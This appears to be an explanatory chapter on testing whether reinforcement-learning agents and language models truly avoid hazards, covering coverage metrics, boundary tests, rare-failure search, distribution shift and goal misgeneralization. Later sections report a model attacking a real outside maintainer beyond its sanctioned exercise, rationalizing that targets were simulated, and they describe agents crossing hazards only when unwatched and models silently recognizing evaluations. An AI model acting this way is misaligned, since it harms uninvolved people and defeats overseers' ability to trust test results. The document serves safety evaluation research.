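Testers also apply coverage to the inside of a neural network. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activated above a threshold. K-multisection coverage began as a criterion of this kind, dividing each neuron's range of activation into K sections. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on such methods. According to the review, these methods assume that greater coverage improves the chance of finding errors, and the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing is still an open problem.

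*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on three language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The study started with a set of harmful requests and added different kinds of prompts. Harmless prompts should add almost nothing to a measure of safety testing, while successful jailbreaks, which get a model to produce content it is trained to refuse, should add a lot. On one benchmark, harmless prompts raised the average of five neuron criteria by 43%, while jailbreaks raised it by only 13%. The simplest criterion was also useless, because the original requests had already activated at least 99% of the neurons.

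Their alternative measures coverage only along directions inside the model that are related to harm:

1. Collect 100 harmful prompts and record the activity they cause in the model's middle layers.
2. Find the 64 directions along which this activity varies most.
3. Measure how strongly each test prompt activates each direction.
4. Compute six coverage scores. One divides each direction into ten bins, like K-multisection coverage. Another is the share of pairs of directions that some prompt activates together. The rest count strongly active directions, the directions that dominate a prompt, the typical combinations that the tests reach, and unusual variants of those combinations.

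On the same benchmark, jailbreaks raised the average of the six scores by 18%. On a second benchmark, harmless prompts raised it by less than 1%, while they raised the neuron criteria by 22%. When Wei and colleagues replaced some of the harmful prompts with harmless ones, the new scores fell by about 5% while the neuron criteria rose by about 17%.

The improvement comes from deciding beforehand which differences matter, and that decision can leave some out. If a kind of harm is absent from the 100 prompts, it may have no direction of its own, and the tests could then miss it without lowering the score. Because the scores describe the test prompts, a model that refuses every request and one that complies with every request could both receive a high score, so the tester still has to record how the model responded.

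### Subtracting the hazardous cells

Some researchers combine coverage and safety in a single number. In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots to learn a range of movements from a few videos of good and bad behaviour. In one experiment the left side of the map was hazardous and the right side safe. They scored each robot's "safe state coverage" by adding 1 for every safe state it covered and subtracting 1 for every hazardous one.

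The score suits its purpose of finding robots that explore widely on the right side of the map, but it is a poor measure of avoidance. A robot that covers 80 safe states and 30 hazardous ones scores 50, the same as a robot that covers 50 safe states and never enters the hazard. A robot that stands still in one safe state scores only 1, even though it has avoided the hazard completely. Two of the methods compared did produce robots that hardly moved within the safe area. Reporting the safe and hazardous counts separately would distinguish all three cases.

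### What an audit has to report

Suppose an audit divides an agent's situations into 1,000 cells, and the tests reached 760. If 200 of the others are unreachable, the tests covered 95% of what they could have. Now suppose that 8 cells contain exposures to the hazard, and all 8 are among the 40 reachable cells that the tests missed. The tests would then have come out the same whatever the agent does at an exposure, so the 95% is no evidence about avoidance. To support a claim about avoidance, an audit needs to report at least the following:

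- How many cells contain exposures, and how many of those the tests reached. The cells must be fine enough to separate exposures from other situations, such as F with the door open from F with the door closed.
- Which cells are unreachable, and how the testers know. In the running example, a closed door rules out the cell "H with the door closed" for every policy. A cell that no test happened to reach may still be reachable.
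- How many independent runs reached each exposure cell. Exposures are the denominator for a violation rate, and coverage counts a cell once however often the tests return to it.
- What counted as a failure, with entries into the hazard listed separately.

One clean run in each of 299 exposure cells limits the average entry rate across those cells to about 1%, at 95% confidence. For any single cell, one clean run is compatible with an entry rate as high as 95%, so a tighter limit on that cell requires repeated runs. These should begin from different starts within the cell, since exact replays count as one trial.

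The starting states used in an audit should also be new. He, Shi and colleagues retrained their agents on runs where the challenger had done better, then replayed the starts that had led to safety failures. For Walker2D, failures from those starts fell from about 252 to 6, but a new two-hour search with CureFuzz still found 105 failures.

Most of these studies count more than hazards as failures. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a car in CARLA "crashed" if it hit something or failed to arrive within 200 steps. An agent that waited forever in front of an open door would count as having crashed under the time limit, although it never entered H. Counting such cases as failures could make a cautious agent look dangerous.

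Some failures also reflect the test more than the agent. A mutation might place a car one metre from a wall at high speed, where every policy would crash, or place the agent in the running example inside H at the first step. Neither failure shows that the agent is willing to enter a hazard. To exclude impossible tests, Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the task from the same start. This check also discards genuine faults that the two policies share. It doesn't establish that the start is plausible, because a skilled policy might recover from an arrangement of cars that would never occur on a road.

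A failure from a starting state that never occurs in use has little bearing on the claim that the agent will rarely enter the hazard in use. It may count against the claim that the agent has an internalized constraint, provided that the agent could have avoided the hazard and could tell what it was facing. An audit can let readers judge this by reporting, for each failure, how far the starting state was from those the agent meets in ordinary runs and whether another policy avoided the hazard from there.

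## Tests that bring the agent to the hazard

An engineer can find out what an agent does at an exposure by creating one. The experiment follows from the definition of an internalized constraint. The engineer makes the hazard reachable, makes entering it worthwhile judged by the task reward alone, and observes whether the agent goes in. The engineer also needs a control, an agent trained on the same task in the same way but with no chance to learn the constraint. In the running example, the closed-door agent is the control for the penalized agent.

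Without a control, the result is easy to misread. A closed-door agent that takes the long route 98% of the time from habit has a 78% chance of completing 12 open-door runs without entering H. If the penalized agent also avoids H in all 12 runs, the engineer learns very little about the penalty's effect. Over 299 runs, that closed-door agent would have only a 0.2% chance of never entering H, so the same result from the penalized agent would be much stronger evidence. Training results also vary with the random seed, so it is safer to compare several agents of each kind.

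### Opening a blocked route

The simplest test in the running example is to open the door and change nothing else. The agent still starts at F and knows the rest of the map. If it now enters H, the door was keeping it out. Switching off a shield, as in the Snake experiments, is the same kind of test.

If the agent stays out, it may be avoiding H, or it may be ignoring the open door. Two variations help to tell these apart. In one, a harmless cell replaces H, so the short route is safe. In the other, H stays but three harmless cells separate it from G. The route through H then returns 0.59, less than the long route's 0.6561, so even an agent that has not learned to avoid H has no reason to take it.

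| Agent at F with the door open | Short route through H | Shortcut through a harmless cell | Longer route through H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids H | Stays out | Goes in | Stays out |
| Indifferent to H, good at the task | Goes in | Goes in | Stays out |
| Takes the long route from habit | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Goes through any open door | Goes in | Goes in | Goes in |

The agent has to be able to see which version it is facing, and it needs some experience of shortcuts. The closed-door agent has never used one, so it might ignore a harmless shortcut for that reason alone. The engineer should also freeze the policy, because an agent that keeps learning could find out about H during the test.

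### Starting beside the hazard

Starting every episode at an exposure yields 299 exposures in 299 episodes, whereas collecting that many takes about 25,000 episodes when the door is seldom open. But this design skips the earlier choices that might have kept the agent away from the hazard, and it can put the agent somewhere it has never been. A warehouse robot that always stays two metres from the stairs may not have learned how to recover with one wheel over the edge. If it falls, the cause may be that it has not learned to avoid going down the stairs or that it was unable to back away.

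The engineer can separate incompetence from indifference by testing the skill without the hazard. They can put the robot in the same position at a mock ledge with a one-centimetre drop and reward it for returning to the middle of the floor. If it can't manage that, its fall at the real stairs is little evidence of whether it was willing to fall. If it backs away easily from the mock ledge but drives down the real stairs when that is the quickest way to its goal, lack of skill probably isn't the reason.

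Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, automated the choice of starting points. They restart the agent at or near boundary states, where it can still avoid failure but some action could make failure certain. In the running example, F with the door open is a boundary state. The method works as follows:

1. Search the simulator for any sequence of actions that completes the task, following one path as far as it goes before trying another.
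2. Whenever the search enters an unsafe state, back up and try a different action.
3. When the search reaches the goal, mark the states on the successful path where it had to back up. These are the boundary states.
4. Replay the path's actions up to a boundary state, then hand control to the agent. The test fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps.

Actions can have random results, so the search repeats each one. If the rarest result has a 10% chance, 22 repetitions give a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. The same formula bounds the violation rate after a log with no violations. Other tests start the agent a few steps before or after the boundary state, or force every possible combination of the last few actions before the agent takes control.

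Tappler and colleagues tried this on agents that play Super Mario Bros. They ran each test ten times and gave the agent 40 steps. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of the basic boundary tests, and an agent with a larger set of actions failed about 38%.

The results fit both incompetence and indifference. The 38% agent failed least at the early boundary states, which training had explored the most, so lack of practice may explain many of its failures. But Tappler and colleagues also suggest that the penalty for losing a life may have been too small to make this agent play safely. Across all agents and stages of training, higher reward went with fewer failures (a correlation of −0.7). This seems to favour lack of skill, but part of the correlation arises because losing a life itself reduces reward.

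*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that the search will also miss some hazards unless the successful path passes boundary states leading to every unsafe state. Trying every action from every state on the path also takes a lot of computation when there are many actions. The starts that look most dangerous are not always the ones where an agent fails. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent could succeed at a difficult task and fail at an easier one.

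### Searching for rare failures

Some agents fail so rarely that testers don't know which starting conditions lead to failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a predictor to estimate the chance of failure from each starting condition. A good agent produces too few failures to train the predictor, so they used records of the same agent from earlier in training, when it failed more often. To find a failure, they drew many ordinary starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated the process.

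Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot that has to stay upright, with five agents for each task. The median car agent took about 1,000 episodes to fail under random testing and 5 under the guided search. For the humanoid, the figures were 110,000 and 33. Training the humanoid had taken about 300,000 episodes, and random testing would have needed more than that for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 had not failed by the end of random testing, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. The researchers used the guided search to identify the weaker versions quickly and select one that was more than three times as reliable.

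A search that concentrates on dangerous starts overstates how often the agent fails in ordinary use, so the tester has to correct the measured failure rate. If f(x) is the predicted chance of failure from start x, the most efficient scheme picks each start with probability proportional to its ordinary probability times √f(x), then weights each failure in proportion to 1/√f(x).

Suppose the door is open in 1% of ordinary starts, and f is 25% for those starts and 0.01% for the rest. About 34% of the tests then have the door open. If the agent enters H in a quarter of those tests, 1,000 tests produce about 84 entries. Each entry counts as 0.03 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 0.25%, which is correct (1% × 25%). Reliably estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes with the predictor and this correction, and 510,000 without the predictor.

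The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in related ways. This holds for the penalized agent, because the predictor would learn from its early visits to H that F with the door open is dangerous. But the closed-door agent never enters H in training, so its data would give the predictor no basis for picking the open door. And if the door is never open in ordinary starts, the search can't reach the exposure, because it only picks from those starts.

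Later tools guide the search in other ways, such as by novelty in CureFuzz or by Lin and colleagues' guesses about which conditions are hardest. When He and colleagues retrained agents on the crashes that CureFuzz found, a new search found 73% fewer crashes. This could mean that the agents had lacked practice in those situations, or that they had not yet learned that crashing there was penalized.

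### Raising the reward for crossing

Raising the reward at G can help to tell a penalty from a strict prohibition. Suppose the door is open, entering H costs 10, and the engineer sets the reward at G to k per step. The returns are then

- short route: 0.81k − 0.9
- long route: 0.6561k.

The short route is better when 0.1539k is more than 0.9, that is, when k exceeds about 5.85. An agent that maximizes reward minus penalty takes the short route above that value, but an agent under a hard prohibition never does. If the first agent also gets the earlier bonus for randomness, its behaviour changes more gradually as k increases.

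| k | Short route | Long route | Return-maximizing agent with the penalty | Share of crossings with the randomness bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.09 | 0.66 | Stays out | 0.06% |
| 5 | 3.15 | 3.28 | Stays out | 21% |
| 6 | 3.96 | 3.94 | Crosses | 56% |
| 10 | 7.20 | 6.56 | Crosses | 99.8% |

A return-maximizing agent's penalty is about 1.71 times the value of k at which it starts to cross. But the test can't prove a prohibition, because an agent that still stays out at k = 100 could have either a prohibition or a penalty of at least 171.

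The test also works on a finished policy only if the agent can observe k and has learned to respond to it. A trained policy chooses actions according to the state, and in the running example the state doesn't include k. If the engineer changes k in the simulator and runs the finished policy, the agent behaves exactly as before, whether it learned from a penalty or is under a prohibition, so if it stays out at k = 1,000, that isn't evidence of either. Even when the agent can observe k, the range used in training matters. If k never went above 5, the penalized agent never had a reason to cross, and what it does at k = 10 depends on how its network extrapolates. An agent that plans ahead using an explicit reward function is easier to test, because the engineer can change the function and let the agent plan again.

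Otherwise, the engineer must retrain the agent with the new reward, which changes what the test measures. If retraining keeps the penalty of 10, the test shows how an agent of this kind responds to that penalty, which the engineer could have calculated. If retraining drops the penalty, any agent that can enter H and explores enough will eventually learn to cross, so the useful measurement is how much longer the penalized agent takes than the control. An agent that never tries the short route during retraining will also stay out of H, but only because it never discovers the higher payoff.

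*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) describes a case where changing the payoff and retraining the agent was informative. The agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It earned 1 point for each of 22 achievements and gained or lost 0.1 for each change in health. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no penalty, and 69% of 10,000 test episodes ended that way.

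Entering lava was often the agent's best option. Late in an episode it had few achievements left to earn, while hunger or thirst would reduce its reward with each health point it lost. Food, water or energy had run low in 99.2% of the states just before it entered lava. In 72% of those states, its estimate of future reward was negative, so ending the episode, for a future reward of zero, was an improvement. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped ending its episodes this way. This is good evidence that the agent entered lava mostly because of the reward rather than a lack of skill. The reward doesn't explain every entry, since the estimate was not negative in the other 28% of states.

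### Looking for the hazard in value estimates

An agent's value estimates may show what it has learned about a hazard before it gets there. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the discounted return from each state. Naderi and colleagues examined their agent's critic by changing only one or two features of a state. In Crafter, for example, the agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. The critic gave the highest value to the version of the state with both the diamond and the pickaxe in 96% of cases, which suggests it had learned the rule.

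In the running example, the informative comparison is between the critic's values for H and B1, the two cells the agent could enter from F. The value of F itself should be the same whether the door is open or closed, because an agent that avoids H takes the long route either way. With a reward of 1 at G and without the factor 1 − γ, B1 is worth 7.29, while H is worth 9 if there is no penalty and −1 if the penalty is 10. A critic that rates H well below B1 has probably learned about the penalty. The closed-door agent's critic has no data on H, so its estimate there could be anything.

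Real value estimates match the locations of hazards less closely. Haroon and Fleming mapped the values that one network had learned across three layouts of a simulated navigation task. The values were lower around hazards, but their rank correlations with distance from the nearest hazard were only 0.43, 0.44 and 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. The dips were shallower around isolated hazards, which were seldom visited in the data. In one layout the goal lay among the hazards, so the agent had to pass through low-value states to reach it. A low value at a hazard therefore does not guarantee that the agent will stay out.

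An engineer can also train a separate model to recognize danger. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains such a model on an agent's whole past experience to predict the chance that the agent will enter an unsafe state in exactly one step, two steps and so on. Suppose the penalized agent entered H on only the first 500 of 10,000 open-door training runs. Because the model describes the agent's past behaviour, it would put the chance of entering H from F in one step at 5%, even though the finished policy never enters H.

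Recognizing a dangerous state is also easier than choosing a safe action in it. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested critics for robots that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Given a random pair of one dangerous case and one safe case, the critics that saw the proposed movement rated the dangerous case higher 78% to 86% of the time. A critic that saw only the state did as well as any of them. When the critics had to rank 16 possible movements from the same state, their accuracy fell to about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. At F with the door open, a critic like this might correctly recognize the danger and still be unable to tell the short route from the long one.

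### Knowing about a harm and avoiding it

An engineer can ask a language model what it knows about a harm and separately observe what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did both after an incident in July 2026. In a cybersecurity exercise with internet access, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the maintainer of a real software project who had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

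Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated, so it might simply have been mistaken. The full study, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by starting the model beside the hazard:

1. They took the record of the incident up to the moment before the attack and condensed it into a summary, as models often do on long tasks.
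2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. In some runs, the model carried on with the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator produced the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.
4. In others, they asked the model directly whether the attack was within the exercise and whether it would harm a real person.

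After about four additions, most of the model's answers described the attack as harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so it was able to refrain. The instruction had much more effect on its behaviour than the information about harm. With so few runs, the true attack rate under the instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

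Asking a model about harm also makes it think about harm, which it may not do while working. Across the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, it often relied on poor evidence. For instance, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which they interpret as "motivated reasoning". Anthropic made similar edits to the record of a separate incident and observed that Mythos 5's actions there were consistent with knowing that it was on the real internet.

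Whatever the explanation, a correct answer to a direct question was poor evidence that the model would avoid the harm. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked even in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them. The models other than Mythos 5 were also continuing a plan that Mythos 5 had begun, and they might never have reached that point by themselves.

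Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also gave eight models 100 simulated exercises in which no attack was yet under way. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to attack an outside party, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted attacks | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
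| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked in the exercises, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw obstacles in its way. In the replay, which started at a point where the attack was ready to carry out, GPT-5.5 often attacked, so its restraint in the exercises looks much more like a response to those obstacles than a learned constraint. Opus 5.5 didn't attack in the replay either, which is better evidence of avoidance, although it also showed more awareness that it might be in a test of its alignment.

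## When the environment changes

Opus 5.5's clean results came from simulated exercises, and the model may behave differently in real use. The same doubt applies to every visit rate, because each one describes an agent under particular conditions. A difference between the conditions in which engineers recorded the visits and those in which people use the agent is called distribution shift. Several kinds of change can break an inference from past visits. In the running example, they could look like this:

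- New starting states. The log contains only runs that start with the door closed, but in use some start with it open.
- New dynamics. The floor at F becomes slippery, so an agent setting off on the long route sometimes slides into H.
- A hazard that moves or looks different. The danger moves from H to B2, or someone repaints it.
- New payoffs. The reward at G rises tenfold.
- New cues. A light at F comes on when somebody is watching.

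If the hazard moves to B2 and the agent can't see this, the agent still takes the long route and its occupancies stay the same, but it now spends 0.081 of its discounted time on the hazard. Similarly, in the tests that raised the reward at G, a finished policy that can't observe the new reward keeps to its old route.

### How far a fixed policy's visits can move

If the agent has stopped learning, there is a limit on how much its visits can change. Let μ and μ′ be its state occupancies before and after the shift, and ν and ν′ the probabilities of starting in each state. P(s|x) and P′(s|x) are the probabilities of moving from x to s when this policy chooses the actions. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no states in common. The limit takes four steps to derive:

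1. The flow equations hold in both environments, so μ(s) = (1 − γ)ν(s) + γ Σ μ(x)P(s|x), and the same is true of μ′, ν′ and P′.
2. Subtract one equation from the other, then add and subtract γ Σ μ(x)P′(s|x). This gives μ′(s) − μ(s) = (1 − γ)(ν′(s) − ν(s)) + γ Σ (μ′(x) − μ(x))P′(s|x) + γ Σ μ(x)(P′(s|x) − P(s|x)).
3. Take absolute values and sum over s. Let D be the L1 distance between the occupancies, D₀ the distance between the starting distributions, and E the average L1 change in dynamics, weighted by the old occupancies μ. Applying the same transition probabilities to two distributions can't push them further apart, so D ≤ (1 − γ)D₀ + γD + γE.
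4. Move γD to the left and divide by 1 − γ:

D ≤ D₀ + γ/(1 − γ) × E.

*Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) uses the same add-and-subtract step to compare two policies in one environment. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* obtains the same constant, γ/(1 − γ), for that case.

Suppose the log comes from open-door runs on a dry floor, where the agent always took the long route, and the floor is now slippery, so the agent slides from F into H 3% of the time. The dynamics at F change by 0.06 in L1 distance, and F has an occupancy of 0.1, so E is 0.006. With γ = 0.9, the limit on D is 0.054. No single state can gain more than half of D, so the occupancy of H is at most 0.027, and its actual value is 0.0027.

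The limit is much weaker when the agent looks further ahead. At γ = 0.99 the constant is 99, so an average change of 0.02 limits D only to 1.98, out of a possible 2. An agent that had never entered a hazard could then spend 99% of its discounted time there. For example, suppose the agent passes a junction only at step 0, which gives the junction an occupancy of 0.01. It used to lead to one place where the agent stayed for good, and now it leads to another. The dynamics at that state change by 2, so the average change is 0.02, and D is exactly 1.98.

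Small changes spread over many states do less damage than one large change in a single place. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, assume that no state's dynamics change by more than a set amount, and track how much the two state distributions overlap at each step. If that amount is 0.02, at least 99% of the overlap remains after each step. At γ = 0.99, this limits D to about 0.995, so a previously unvisited hazard could still take up nearly half of the agent's discounted time. Their theorem bounds the change in return. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100, and the standard simulation lemma allows it to change by 99. Their version allows 49.75, and they construct a two-state example that reaches this bound.

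Opening the door in the running example does not change the dynamics. Stepping towards H from F with the door open would always have led into H, but no logged run started with the door open. If every run now starts that way, D₀ is 2 and the bound allows any occupancy of H. If only 1% of runs do, D₀ is 0.02, and the occupancy of H can rise by at most 0.01 whatever the agent has learned, solely because so few runs are exposed.

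### Patients the agent has never treated

Insulin affects people differently, so a policy that keeps one patient safe can harm another. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kwon, Lamp and Feng measured how much this matters in a simulator where an agent recommends insulin doses and meals. They used eight algorithms that train for reward under a cost limit. The patients had type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one, and were children, adolescents or adults, which made 72 combinations of algorithm, diabetes group and age group.

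Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on a single patient in runs of one simulated day, then tested it without retraining on nine other patients in runs of seven days. They measured time in range (the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL) and a risk index that counts low glucose more heavily than high.

They also tested a shield that runs only after training. It pairs the policy's top-ranked doses with possible meals, forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair, and lowers the probability of pairs forecast to lead to dangerous levels. If glucose is already below 60, the shield blocks insulin and orders carbohydrates. The last three columns of the table give the percentage-point change in time in range when the shield is on.

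| Algorithm | Training patients | Unseen patients | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
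| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

Kwon and colleagues aimed for more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. Every algorithm except PCPO met both targets on average on the training patients, but none met either target on unseen patients. PCPO was already unsafe on the training patients, who were out of range most of the time. Training on one patient is a severe test of generalization, and the longer runs may account for some of the drop.

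With the shield on, 14 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type met both limits, compared with 2 without it. Gains of 13 points or more occurred only for type 2 patients with pumps. For type 2 patients without pumps, glucose levels swung more widely with the shield on under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag, even though time in range improved.

The shield's guarantee against low glucose holds only if the forecasts rarely overestimate glucose by more than the safety margin. Relying on it for a new patient therefore also assumes that distribution shift won't make larger overestimates common. The forecasting model adapts to each patient's recent data, which helps with stable differences between people. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could still make the forecasts wrong.

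### Obstacles in new places and numbers

An agent may have learned to avoid certain places rather than the type of hazard they contained. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a small grid with a penalty of 50 for each collision, then put new obstacles across the route it had learned. Without a shield, the agent followed its old route and hit one. On another grid, they closed a gate that had been open in training, and the agent ran into it at the second step. The agent observed only its own coordinates, so it could not detect either change. Its record before each change was evidence only that it avoided particular cells on that map.

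An agent that can see a hazard may still fail to avoid it after it moves, if the hazard never moved in training. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues describe a grid where agents can see every cell and have to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. When the bridge moved by one cell, agents trained with either of two algorithms behaved erratically. Some ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole run. The agents had trained on a single layout, so they had never needed to use what they saw of the lava.

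Adding obstacles can also lead to more collisions. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained groups of three robots to reach their goals among three obstacles, or six in three-dimensional tasks. They then added robots and obstacles without enlarging the map. As the number of robots grew, those trained to be safe through penalties or cost limits had more and more collisions. Crowding could explain part of this increase, since more robots on the same map meet each other more often.

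Their own method stayed almost perfectly safe because a fixed controller, which learns nothing, corrects every movement. When the robots followed a simple rule for heading towards the goal, only 32% to 74% finished safely, depending on the task. Adding the controller, before any learning, raised this to between 97% and nearly 100%. The learned part mostly helped the robots reach their goals. As with a shield, a clean record from this system would mostly be evidence about the controller.

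### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The agents at the lava lake stopped acting competently when the layout changed. An agent can also stay competent but pursue a goal its designers never intended, which is called goal misgeneralization. This happens when pursuing either of two goals earns the same reward in training, but the goals require different behavior later.

The best-known example is from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully. Because the two locations had coincided throughout training, no record of visits from that period could have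 shown whether the agents were seeking the coin or the end of the level.

The same ambiguity affects avoidance. If H was the only red cell in training, an agent that avoids H and an agent that avoids red cells leave identical logs. If someone then repaints H green, the agent that avoids red has no reason to stay out of it. If someone paints B1 red, that same agent might avoid a harmless route.

More recent experiments suggest that an agent's behaviour in new conditions also depends on how it trained, including stages it finished long ago. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents trained on one object, and 96 then trained on a further object. Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded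 which object it reached first.

Training had not rewarded consistent choices between objects, but the agents mostly chose consistently. When each object was given a single score for how strongly the agent preferred it, the scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Shape usually mattered more than colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross would tend to prefer a blue cross to a red ring.

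Agents trained on two objects in sequence still favoured features of the first, even when the second lacked them. If both objects had the same colour, for example, agents became more attracted to that colour and learned less about the second object's shape. Reversing the training order could therefore produce quite different preferences. Researchers could not detect this from logs of the last stage alone, because by then the agent sees only the object it is being trained to find.

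Brown and Young studied objects that agents seek. It is not yet known whether learned avoidance persists in the same way, but an engineer would be unwise to assume that the last round of training replaced everything before it. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training tasks. A similar model for hazards could help testers choose which changes to try.

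### Watched and unwatched runs

A cue can change what the agent does without changing the danger. In Absent Supervisor, a grid from Leike and colleagues' collection, the punishment cell reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the runs, and the agent can see when. The designers want the agent to take the long way round every time.

Agents trained with either of Leike and colleagues' algorithms learned to go round the cell when the supervisor was there and cut through it when the supervisor was away, which is exactly what their reward favoured. Each agent in effect had two policies, and the average crossing rate of 50% described neither. An agent that ignored the supervisor and crossed at random on half of its runs would have the same average.

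The average is most misleading when nearly all the logged runs had a supervisor. The table compares the crossing rates of two agents as the share of runs with a supervisor falls.

| Agent | 99% of runs watched | 50% watched | None watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses only when unwatched | 1% | 50% | 100% |
| Crosses on 1% of runs, watched or not | 1% | 1% | 1% |

As with the door at F, the 99% log distinguishes the two agents only if it also records whether the supervisor was present. Leike and colleagues compare the problem to diesel cars whose emissions changed when the car detected a test.

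### Models that recognize tests

Language models can find such cues in the text of a task even when nobody put them there deliberately. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that an early Claude model, asked to find information in a long document, remarked that an out-of-place sentence was probably a test. The paper compares this with psychology experiments in which people behave differently because they know somebody is studying them.

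Models often don't mention that they have noticed an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 also had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words.

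OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organization Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of the model's samples at high reasoning effort. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advised readers to take the evaluation awareness findings into account.

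Test results for this model depend on the setting. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Later that month, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues' exercises also reversed OpenAI's ranking of the two models. The tasks differ in many ways, and evaluation awareness is only one possible explanation. But an engineer who had seen only OpenAI's result, or only the result of the exercises, would have been wrong about which model was safer in the other test.

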